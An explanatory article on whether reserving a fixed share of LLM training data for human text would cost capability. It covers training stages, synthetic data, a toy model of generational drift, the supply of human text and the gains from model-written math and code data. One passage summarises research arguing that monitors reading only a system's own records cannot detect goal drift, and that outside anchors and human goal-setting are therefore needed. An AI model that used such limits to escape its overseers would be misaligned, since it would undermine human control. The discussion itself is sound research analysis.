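# The capability cost of reserving a share of AI training for human data

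## What would it mean to reserve a share of training for human data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from very large amounts of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of it. Developers now also train models on text written by other models, and in some stages of training they use little else. Reserving a human share would require at least a fixed fraction of a model's training data to come from people. The aim is to keep AI systems close to human values as AI does more of the work of building its successors. The rule may make models less capable, because model-written data often improves their math and programming more than human writing does.

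### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. Developers measure training data in tokens.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides training into two parts, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining starts with a network that has random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. The developer adjusts them to make the network better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and many facts but is not yet much use for practical tasks. Post-training uses more specific data to teach the model to follow instructions or do a particular kind of job. Many developers now add a stage between the two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*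 (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase on more specialized data, such as code, mathematics and instructions, mixed with general text.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents each stage of training in unusual detail. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens, with greater weight on long documents, reasoning, coding and records of AI agents at work. Post-training combined reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate finished demonstrations. The demonstrations totaled 330 billion tokens,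 and two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model itself writes every token that it learns to produce, and only the task, the score and whatever its tools return come from outside. The model makes a group of attempts at each task (32 in K2-Horizon's training for office work), and a program or another model scores them. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average, then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same score, the procedure drops the group because the comparison provides no information. Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the scorer is an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a known answer to a mathematics problem.

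### Sorting data by origin

Human data here means text, code, demonstrations or judgments that people produce without a model writing them. A judgment might be a reader's choice of the better of two answers. Synthetic data is training data that a model writes, and the amount of human material that goes into it varies considerably.

Rephrased data stays closest to a human source. A model rewrites an existing document, changing the wording but keeping the facts that a person supplied. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested two prompts on web pages, one asking for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia and the other for the same information as questions and answers. Small models can do this work, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), because they do not have to supply the knowledge themselves, so rephrasing takes little enough compute to use at the scale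 of pretraining.

A model can also write from a prompt alone, with no source document. Textbook-style lessons are the usual example. Both the content and the wording then come from what the model absorbed in training. In distillation, one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and so takes on some of its behavior. K2-Horizon's fine-tuning demonstrations are distilled data. The last kind of data is a model's own scored attempts.

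Some documents are not clearly human or synthetic. The K2-Horizon team took about 21 million code changes that programmers had submitted to public projects and asked a model to write the programmer's possible reasoning before each edit. They then inserted that reasoning around the real code. This produced 14.6 million documents, totaling 181 billion tokens, in which people wrote the code and a model wrote the reasoning. Such a document is partly human if the share is measured in tokens, but if it is measured in documents, someone has to define whether the whole document counts as human or synthetic. Rephrased text raises the same problem.

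### The proposal and the worry behind it

When developers train new models on data written by earlier ones, the human share can shrink with each generation. A developer who starts at 80 percent human data and halves the share with every new model reaches 5 percent at the fifth. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove people, if developers choose the data that gives the best test scores each time. Reserving a minimum share for human data would stop the decline at a chosen level.

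The proposal rests on the premise that human text conveys human values better than model output does, which not everyone in alignment research accepts. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes filling the training text with the desired values from the start, and regards having existing models rewrite the data as the most practical way to do that. In one version, a well-behaved teacher model writes everything its student ever sees, so the human share is reduced to zero for the sake of alignment. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, and a quota measured in tokens would count those passages like any others. The case for a minimum human share therefore has to be that drift over many generations of models is a worse danger than the faults in human writing.

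Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, gives that danger a mathematical form. His subject is whether theories of human crime will still fit AI agents, so he needs to know whether agents will go on behaving like people. In his toy model the training data at step t is a mixture:

D(t) = α(t) × human data + (1 − α(t)) × synthetic data

At each training step, a proportion α of the data comes from humans, and the previous model generates the rest. The statistical distance between the model's behavior and a fixed description of typical human behavior is δ. With each step, α falls and δ rises. Over many steps, the process may settle on a stable model that behaves unlike people.

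Campedelli assumes both the fall in α and the rise in δ. He calls the first assumption reasonable because good human text is getting scarce, and he describes the second as his "central hypothesis". The model is a precise statement of the worry, but its equations do not derive the rise in δ, because they leave open how training turns a mixture of data into behavior and how much error each generation adds. His main text nonetheless presents growing divergence as something the analysis shows.

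A small extension, with assumptions that are not Campedelli's, shows what a floor might do. Let each model inherit its predecessor's deviation from human behavior in proportion to the synthetic share, and let it add a fresh deviation e of its own:

next deviation = (1 − α) × present deviation + e

If α stays at 0.3, the deviation levels off at e/0.3, or about 3.3 times e. At 0.1 it levels off at 10 times e, and at zero it grows by e in every generation. On these assumptions, a minimum share of human data limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it, and the first few percent reduce it the most. But the errors of successive models might partly cancel, and tests or human reviewers might filter out the worst of them. Distance from human behavior is also a poor measure of harm, because it increases when a model learns to prove theorems no person could prove.

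Campedelli extends the toy model to several models that train on one another's output. If a chain of influence connects them all, drift in one can reach the rest. Such links are ordinary practice; K2-Horizon, for example, had two outside teachers. A developer's exposure to drift therefore depends partly on the share of human data that other developers keep.

### Reference points from outside

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when a system's own records can settle whether it has drifted from the goal set by the people in charge of it. Suppose two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system kept its goal in one and lost it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. In their example, bibliography entries for a real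 paper and an invented one can look equally complete, and only a search of the literature tells them apart. They use "anchor" for any point where such outside information, or a human decision about the goal, enters the system.

Li and colleagues want anchors in training, among other places. They argue that developers who train generative models must choose what original or verified material to keep, because that choice helps hold the model to goals that people have approved. This is the closest they come to a data quota, but they name no fraction, and their argument doesn't need one. An anchor can be a set of reliable labels, a written specification or an institutional procedure, and they accept that machines can do much of the routine checking. They consider human judgment indispensable for setting and revising the goals. A model trained on no human text could therefore meet their standard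 if people wrote its specification and kept the power to change it, and a model trained on 30 percent human text could fail if nobody had that power. The case for reserving a share of training tokens has to rest on evidence about how those tokens affect a model.

### Alignment tax and binding floors

Researchers call the price of making a model safer the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference in test scores:

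tax = general capability before safety training − general capability after it

Some researchers trace part of the capability loss from safety training to interference, where adjustments that make the model safer disturb parameters that support its other skills. A human share would reduce capability for a different reason, because the developer would use part of the training on data from which the model learns less per token. There is also no "before" model to measure, so the natural comparison is between two models trained with equal computing power, one on the developer's preferred mix of data and the other on the mix the rule requires. Alternatively, one can hold capability fixed and measure the compute multiplier, which is the computing power needed under the rule divided by the computing power needed without it. A multiplier of 1.2 means the rule requires 20 percent more computing power.

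Whether a floor on the human share of training data reduces capability depends on how much human data the developer would have used anyway. Call the human share that a developer would choose with only capability in mind the unforced share, h\*. The K2-Horizon team chose its pretraining mix by predicting benchmark scores for several candidates, which is roughly how developers arrive at an unforced share in practice. A floor is binding if it is above h\*. If h\* is 50 percent, a floor of 30 percent has no immediate effect, though it may still protect against a later decline in the human share. If h\* is 10 percent, the same floor binds, and the developer has to fill another 20 percent of the training data with human data it would rather not use.

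### Thirty percent of what?

Training stages differ in how much human data they would use without a rule, and in what would be counted. The table applies a 30 percent rule to K2-Horizon's largest model.

| Stage | Amount used | What 30 percent comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion tokens of human text |
| Mid-training | 1.9 trillion tokens | 0.57 trillion tokens of human text |
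| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion tokens | 99 billion tokens of human demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning, one batch for tool use | 2,048 scored attempts | about 614 attempts with some human part |

If the rule covered the total of the first three rows, the developer would need about 5.2 trillion human tokens. Pretraining alone could meet that requirement if 34 percent of its tokens were human. The later stages, which do most to teach the model how to act, could then use no human data. A separate minimum for each stage would prevent that but would require clear boundaries between stages. K2-Horizon's developers deliberately blur those boundaries by introducing agent demonstrations, once typical of post-training, at the start of mid-training.

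In fine-tuning, the human share of a dataset depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. K2-Horizon's coding demonstrations average about 30,000 tokens each. If a set of 100 examples contains 70 model-written demonstrations of that average length and 30 human-written answers of 300 tokens each, it is 30 percent human by example but less than half of one percent human by token. Reserving a share of tokens would therefore be far harder than reserving the same share of examples. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person writes 500 words an hour, writing 99 billion new tokens would take about 74,000 years of full-time work.

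In reinforcement learning, the model writes every attempt, so a rule could not simply count human text. It could instead require that people set 30 percent of the tasks, which in the tool-use batch means about 5 of 16. It could require that people score 30 percent of the attempts, which over the 100 steps of that training run means more than 61,000 human judgments. Or it could replace 30 percent of the updates with imitation of human demonstrations, though that share of the training would no longer be reinforcement learning. A token count would also depend on whether it included text the model only reads. In K2-Horizon's training for web search, about 84 percent of the tokens in an attempt were material returned by the search tools, including web pages and Wikipedia passages, which the model does not learn to produce. A developer who counted those tokens might report a mostly human stage,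 even though none of the text the model learns to write is human.

No law appears to set a minimum human share at any of these stages, and no laboratory is known to have published such a policy, though there may be exceptions in Chinese rules or internal laboratory practice. The nearest legal requirements concern disclosure. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets, which must include whether the system uses synthetic data generation, according to LexBlog's *California enacts additional generative AI bills touching on training data* (2024). In the European Union, providers use the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to report whether they created synthetic data for training and which models generated it, but they don't have to give the exact mix. They report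 the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being anything above 10 trillion tokens, so the provider of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would tick the same boxes for size and synthetic data whether people had written 5 percent of them or 95 percent.

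## How much of today's training data comes from people, and how much more is there?

Developers rarely state their unforced share, the share of human data they would choose without a rule, but several teams that released open models in 2026 describe their pretraining data in enough detail to estimate it. The estimates range from about 30 percent to almost 90 percent. Some of that range comes from real differences between the models, and the rest comes from whether human text that a model has rewritten is counted as human.

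### Human and synthetic text in open models

Poolside, a company that builds coding models, relied on human text the most. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two models on more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. Synthetic data made up about 13 percent of the mix for the smaller model, XS.2, so as much as 87 percent was human. Most of the synthetic data was rephrased web pages, scientific documents and code. Poolside began rephrasing on this scale after training the larger model, M.1, on a mix that repeated its best sources too often.

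Trinity Large, a model from Arcee AI, used much more synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix that the data company DatologyAI prepared. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the mix: about 6.5 trillion of English web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of them went into the mix, at most about 60 percent of it was human. But nearly all the synthetic text began as human documents that a model rephrased or reorganized, so a rule that counted rephrased text as human would classify almost all of Trinity's data as human.

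*K2-Horizon* gives the fullest breakdown. Its developers trained four of their models on a 22-trillion-token corpus and count about 10 trillion of those tokens as synthetic. Nearly 17 percent of the corpus consists of worked solutions to problems, with the reasoning written out. The production mix descends from a candidate that had these proportions:

| Category | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% |
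| Synthetic explanations, plans and arguments based on retrieved web pages | 16.4% |
| Source code | 13.4% |
| Synthetic mathematical reasoning | 12.7% |
| Synthetic code and code reasoning | 11.6% |
| Text in other languages | 5.0% |
| Instructions and answers, mostly synthetic | 4.1% |

The four synthetic categories add up to 44.8 percent, or about 10 trillion tokens of 22 trillion. The remaining 55 percent also includes model-written text. In the web category, much of it came from Nemotron, a group of public datasets that the chipmaker NVIDIA assembled. Models produced about three-quarters of the Nemotron web text that the K2 team kept, in the form of rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs. The team lists 5.6 trillion tokens of Nemotron web text and 1.9 trillion tokens of its own high-quality web pages. If it sampled the two in proportion to their size, a little over half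 of the web category was synthetic. Almost a quarter of the source code was synthetic too. Excluding those parts, people wrote about 31 percent of the mix. This estimate could be off by several percentage points because the team may have sampled its sources unevenly.

The human share of a model's training data can be hard to express as a single percentage. Motif Technologies trained *Motif 3* (2026) on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70 percent of them from Nemotron. Motif started from all the public Nemotron pretraining releases, whereas the K2 team had dropped the lower-quality web pages, so the three-quarters figure doesn't apply to Motif's data. Some of the remaining 30 percent was synthetic too. General text dominated at the start of training, and the proportions of mathematics, code and synthetic question-answer pairs rose later, so the human share could have been quite different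 by the end.

Yandex sorted the 17.5 trillion training tokens for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) into three classes. Natural data includes web pages, books, scientific papers and public code. Semi-synthetic data includes rewritten web pages and model-written solutions to existing problems. Fully synthetic data consists of tasks and solutions that models generated from scratch. Because of the cost, Yandex rewrote only about 30 percent of its factual web documents. The mix a developer uses today therefore partly reflects the price of generating synthetic data, and the human share that developers choose may fall as generation gets cheaper.

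For the three models with usable figures, the treatment of rephrased text matters as much as the choice of model.

| Model | Human share if rephrased text is synthetic | Human share if rephrased text is human |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | about 87% | 87% or more |
| Trinity Large | about 60% | nearly 100% |
| K2-Horizon | about 31% | about 55% |

All three would meet a 30 percent floor on human pretraining data, though K2-Horizon only barely under the stricter count. K2-Horizon would fall short of a 50 percent floor under the stricter count, but all three would meet it under the looser one. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where models write most of the text, almost any floor would require a larger share of human data.

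### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, but no comparable breakdown of their training data appears to be public. The available information mostly shows that they use synthetic data, but not how much. Semafor reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had trained its newest model on some synthetic text, and that several technology companies were paying people with writing skills or expert knowledge to produce more text.

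The evidence is somewhat better on where these companies have added computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the improvements came from post-training, especially more reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same change across the leading developers, which mainly scaled up pretraining until 2023 and have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning. A company that works this way can keep its human pretraining text fixed while a growing share of training consists of the model's own attempts.

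### The share of computing power in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes up a small part of training in some models and most of it in others. For K2-Horizon's largest model, a rough calculation gives about 5 percent. *K2-Horizon* reports 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens and 4.7 days of reinforcement learning along the longest chain of runs. The team trained five specialist versions with reinforcement learning, some of them at the same time. If each version ran for the full 4.7 days on as many chips as the fine-tuning used, the chips could have processed about 900 billion tokens in total at the speed of fine-tuning. All the stages of training together, counted the same way, come to about 18 trillion tokens.

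Composer 1.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, is at the other end of the range. Cursor disclosed that it had spent more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by Digital Applied, a consulting agency. Digital Applied also says that this is now true of the leading laboratories in general, but it doesn't establish that, and one company that specializes in coding is weak evidence for the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of the computing power used in training is somewhere between a few percent and more than half, and that it has been rising at the companies with the strongest models.

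The figure also depends on whether training is measured in chip time or arithmetic. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who divided its chip time equally between the two would do a third of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning.

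The human share of training can be much lower when a rule counts computing power instead of tokens. If a developer spends half of its training computation on reinforcement learning and the other half on pretraining with text that is 55 percent human, only about 28 percent of the total goes to learning from human text. The developer would fall short of a 30 percent floor on computation, but would easily meet a 30 percent floor on pretraining tokens.

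### The stock of human text

Epoch AI's most recent estimate of the supply of human text seems to be from June 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means that they excluded text too poor to train on and adjusted for using the rest more than once. Adjusting for reuse raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, so the number of distinct tokens is closer to 60 to 150 trillion.

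The amounts are larger before any adjustment for quality or reuse. The technical paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, later revised) estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens, the indexed web 510 trillion, and the whole web 3,100 trillion. These estimates exclude private material such as instant messages, which the researchers thought developers were unlikely to use at scale for legal reasons.

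A training run of 30 trillion tokens needs 9 trillion human tokens to meet a 30 percent floor and 15 trillion to meet a 50 percent floor. Those amounts are 3 and 5 percent of the central estimate of the supply of human text, or 9 and 15 percent of the low end of the confidence interval. The supply is therefore large enough to meet either floor in runs the size of the largest open ones.

Villalobos and colleagues also forecast that developers will be using the whole effective stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Among the open models described above, even the Laguna models trained on only about a tenth as many tokens as that stock contains. Closed laboratories may use far more, and training sets could still grow quickly. If they do, a fixed human share would eventually limit the size of a training run. A developer with S usable human tokens and a required human share of h can train on at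 most S/h tokens in total. With 300 trillion usable human tokens, the limit is 1,000 trillion under a 30 percent floor and 600 trillion under a 50 percent floor.

A developer can train only on text it has collected and kept, which is much less than the world's stock. The K2 team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text and built its training sets from the top two of five grades, which held 1.9 trillion. Adding the human parts of its Nemotron web text, its source code and its text in other languages gives about 7.5 trillion tokens, without subtracting any overlap between the sources. The team would have to use this text about 1.2 times over to reach the 9 trillion tokens for a 30 percent floor, and twice for a 50 percent floor. It could also add some of the 4.9 trillion tokens of lower-grade web text that it left out. Limits on legal access can reduce the usable amount further, and new entrants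 may have less legal access than established companies.

Better collection and filtering can make more human text available. Yandex looked for web pages that would help its model answer factual questions and checked whether its corpus contained them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that only 35 percent of these pages had reached the final corpus. Yandex's filters had removed 24 percent, and the other 41 percent had never been in its raw data. When Poolside replaced fixed filtering rules with a system that ranked pages, it recovered about 34 percent of the high-quality documents that the old rules had excluded.

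### AI text on the web

Web text is becoming a less reliable source of human writing. People wrote nearly all the web text posted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Pages published since then may be written by people, models or both, and most carry no label. Detectors make mistakes, particularly on text that a person has edited, so estimates of the AI-written share of these pages depend on the detector and how it treats mixed authorship. Motif's training data, for example, runs through March 2026, so it includes more than three years of these pages.

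The effect of synthetic web text on a human-share rule depends on how much of the corpus is new. Suppose that pages from after 2022 make up 20 percent of a developer's web text, and that models wrote half of the text on those pages. One-tenth of the text counted as human is then synthetic. If the developer fills 30 percent of its training mix with this text, the true human share is 27 percent, and meeting a 30 percent floor would take about 33 percent. That error is manageable today, but it grows with each year of new pages. Synthetic text also makes old text more valuable, because a date before late 2022 is the simplest evidence that a person wrote it. But meeting the floor with old text has a drawback, because a model also needs to learn about recent events.

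### How often human text can be repeated

Developers can stretch a limited supply of human text by training on it more than once, and for several years the usual limit was four passes. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model could train on the same dataset about four times and learn almost as much as it would from new data. Further passes gave smaller gains up to about 16, and by 40 the gains had ended. Those experiments used only the repeated dataset, whereas a developer under a human-share rule would mix repeated human text with a steady supply of new synthetic text.

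Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested mixtures of roughly this kind at Apple. In more than 2,000 training runs, they combined a small target dataset, such as German web pages or mathematical text, with general web text that never repeated. The number of times the model sees the target data is:

r = h × total training tokens / unique target tokens

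Here h is the target's share of the mix. As training continues, the model first gets better at predicting new text of the target kind. If r, the number of repetitions, is too high, the model starts to memorize the repeated examples and its predictions get worse. The best number of repetitions increased with training length and reached 15 to 20, well above the old limit of four.

Their explanation is that the general text keeps supplying new material, which slows memorization. They express the declining value of repetition as:

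effective target tokens = unique tokens × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The constant r₁, which the researchers fit to their results, determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 passes of new text, 15 passes would be worth 8.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. Their formula sets no such limit on the general text, so the model can keep improving from it after further repetition adds little.

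The table applies these limits to a run of 30 trillion tokens.

| | 30% human | 50% human |
|---|---|---|
| Human tokens needed | 9 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Unique tokens needed with 4 passes | 2.25 trillion | 3.75 trillion |
| Unique tokens needed with 15 passes | 0.6 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Unique tokens needed with 20 passes | 0.45 trillion | 0.75 trillion |

There are good reasons not to rely on the bottom two rows. The largest model that Sedova and colleagues trained had 805 million parameters, while K2-Horizon's largest has more than 370 billion. In their experiments, larger models memorized faster and had a lower best number of repetitions. The unrepeated text in most of the runs was ordinary web text, and synthetic text may be less varied and so do less to prevent memorization. Finally, they measured how well the model predicted text like the target data, and the gains from repeating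 human text may end sooner for programming or mathematics. But a developer with K2-Horizon's inventory would need only about two passes for a 50 percent floor, which is within even the old limit.

A developer can also fill a quota by using a wider range of text instead of repeating the best. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and compared narrow selections with broader ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, a model that repeated the top 1 percent of documents had a prediction error of 2.80, while a model trained on the rest of the top 10 percent had an error of 2.33. Narrower selections did better in short runs because repetition had not yet become a problem. For a long run, a developer with a binding floor would do better to relax its quality filter than to repeat a small set of excellent documents.

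Rephrasing human text may make it more useful for training than repeating it does, which is partly why a strict minimum share of human data could reduce capability. In a small experiment, Yandex compared training on repeated encyclopedia pages with training on rewritten versions. Repetition alone gave a score of 59.5 percent on questions about the pages. Adding rewrites raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and question-answer pairs raised it by 6.9. Using only the rewrites raised it by 2.3, so the original pages were still useful. In long training runs, Yandex got the gains it expected only after extending the rewriting to a much larger collection of documents.

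### The price of new human writing

Developers who run short of existing text can pay people to write more, but new writing is far too expensive to supply a large share of pretraining data. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, reported for the Associated Press that paying millions of people to write training text was unlikely to be economical. If a writer earns $50 an hour and works at the same 500 words an hour as before, each million tokens costs $75,000, and the 9 trillion tokens for a 30 percent floor would cost $675 billion. Actual rates vary widely with the writer's expertise, but even a tenth of that price would be more than most developers could afford. A pretraining floor therefore has to rely on text that people have written for other reasons.

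In fine-tuning, a 30 percent floor would require 99 billion human tokens for K2-Horizon, which would cost about $7.4 billion. If the rule counted examples instead of tokens, the developer could commission short ones. Suppose the dataset held 11 million examples, which is about right if they averaged 30,000 tokens each. People would have to write 3.3 million of them. At 300 tokens apiece, those would cost about $74 million, one-hundredth as much.

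Human judgments are cheaper still. At the same wage, the roughly 61,000 judgments for K2-Horizon's tool-use training would cost about $500,000 if each took ten minutes, or about $3 million if each took an hour. Checking long and difficult work could require scarcer experts who charge much more. People are also slow, so a training run that scores thousands of attempts in each batch would have to wait for their judgments or use them later, for example to train an automatic scorer.

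## In mathematics and code, how much better is model-generated data than human data?

In fine-tuning, a required human share would probably reduce capability the most in mathematics and programming, because model-written solutions are cheaper than human ones and usually better to train on. When researchers trained the same model on either human or model-written solutions to largely the same problems, the model-written solutions led to test scores 3 to 19 percentage points higher. Much of that advantage seems to come from how models write, since having a model rephrase the human solutions closes part of the gap, and occasionally all of it.

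### Learning from checked attempts

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If an automatic check can identify the successful attempts, a developer can train the model on those alone. These solutions are better than the model's usual output because the check adds information the model did not have.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on a single attempt. One attempt at each problem gives about 200 correct solutions, and sixteen attempts at each give about 3,200. All 16 attempts at a problem fail with probability 0.8^16, or about 2.8 percent, so the correct solutions cover about 972 problems. The developer discards the failures, trains the model to imitate the correct solutions, and repeats the process with the improved model. If the success rate rises to 35 percent, the next round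 gives about 5,600 correct solutions and covers nearly every problem.

This example assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model always solved 200 of the problems and never solved the other 800, sixteen attempts at each would still solve only 200, and training on those solutions would teach it little. Real problem sets fall between these extremes. The loop depends on problems that the model solves occasionally, so the developer has to find harder ones as the model improves.

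A weak check lets errors into the training data. In mathematics, the usual check compares only the final answer with a known one, so solutions with faulty reasoning can pass. The share of accepted solutions that are faulty is highest on the hardest problems, where few attempts are sound. Suppose 5 percent of faulty attempts reach the right answer by luck. If 20 percent of attempts are sound, 16 attempts give an average of 3.2 sound solutions and 0.64 lucky ones, so about one in six accepted solutions is faulty. If only 2 percent are sound, 16 attempts give about 0.3 sound solutions and 0.8 lucky ones, so most accepted solutions are faulty.

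Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds the check into training itself and makes use of the failures too. The version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 3 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +2.1 and each incorrect one about −0.5. A single success among 16 has an advantage of about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem changes the model more than a routine success. The developer needs only problems and a way to check the answers, with no human-written solutions.

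### From Go to mathematics

The best-known program to improve by giving up human data is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Early versions of AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games between people and then from playing themselves, according to DeepMind (2017). AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only from self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the program searched through possible continuations before each move, which usually produced a better move than its neural network alone. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

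That score overstates the effect of the data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added roughly 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained a network of the new design on human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-play network, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. The final AlphaGo Zero also won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and design but had human games and hand-built features.

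In Go, the rules determine the winner, and every game creates new positions to learn from. Mathematics and programming also have good ways to check answers, but they need a supply of problems. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used problems that people had already collected. They had Google's PaLM 2 models generate 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and 64 solutions to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and retrained the original model on them. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger, and both models scored higher than when trained on the human solutions.

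Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model reached 41 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three. On the programming problems, a second round made the results worse. Singh and colleagues suspected the model had overfit to a small set of problems.

DeepSeek used far more problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a base model and used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The training went through the question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. Over the training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

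DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a developer can leave human solutions out of post-training and still get a very strong model. But its base model had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, which presumably included plenty of human mathematics. The scores before and after training also do not show how well the model would have done with human solutions to the same 208,000 questions.

### What the headline scores compare

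Small models trained on large synthetic datasets have scored impressively, but published studies seldom compare them with models trained on human data. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) used Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to produce 14 million question-solution pairs. The 8-billion-parameter base model from the same family scored 67.8 percent on MATH after they fine-tuned it on these pairs, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 51.9 percent. This 15.9-point difference is between training on a dataset built for mathematics and training for a general assistant. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 3.9 points.

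Toshniwal and colleagues also tested the choices behind their dataset one at a time, with the number of examples held equal.

| Change to the synthetic data | Effect on MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| A more concise solution format | +3.9 points |
| Solutions from the 405-billion-parameter teacher instead of the 8-billion-parameter student | +7.8 points |
| 6,500 different questions instead of 1,000 | +10.5 points |

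Models wrote the solutions on both sides of all these comparisons. The effects of format, teacher and variety may not be strictly additive, but together they are large enough to account for a 16-point gain without any difference between human and model authors.

Variety and volume also explain much of the progress in code. The Decoder's *Microsoft-Tsinghua team trains 7B coding model that beats 14B rivals* describes X-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned entirely on synthetic programming tasks. Its pass rate was 43.7 percent with 32,000 tasks, 51.3 percent with 64,000, 57.2 percent with 128,000 and 62.7 percent with 192,000. For the same computing power, 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than 16,000 tasks with four solutions each. Training on X-Coder's data also gave results 6.7 points higher than training on the largest public dataset for code reasoning.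 However, X-Coder's solutions averaged 17,700 tokens, compared with 8,000 in the public dataset, and the extra length may explain the difference.

People have not written enough competition-style tasks to match these volumes, so a developer who had to use human tasks would lose the benefit of scale even if each task were as good as a model-written one. These results do not establish that a model-written task is better than a human one.

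Adding more synthetic data eventually helps less. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues) tested mathematical training data made by recombining concepts extracted from pretraining documents. The gains began to taper off at around 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model came close to its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion. For fine-tuning, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues) also found slow returns. The error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on grade-school problems and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic examples. Ten times as much data would therefore cut errors by about 29 percent on the easier problems and 11 percent on the harder ones.

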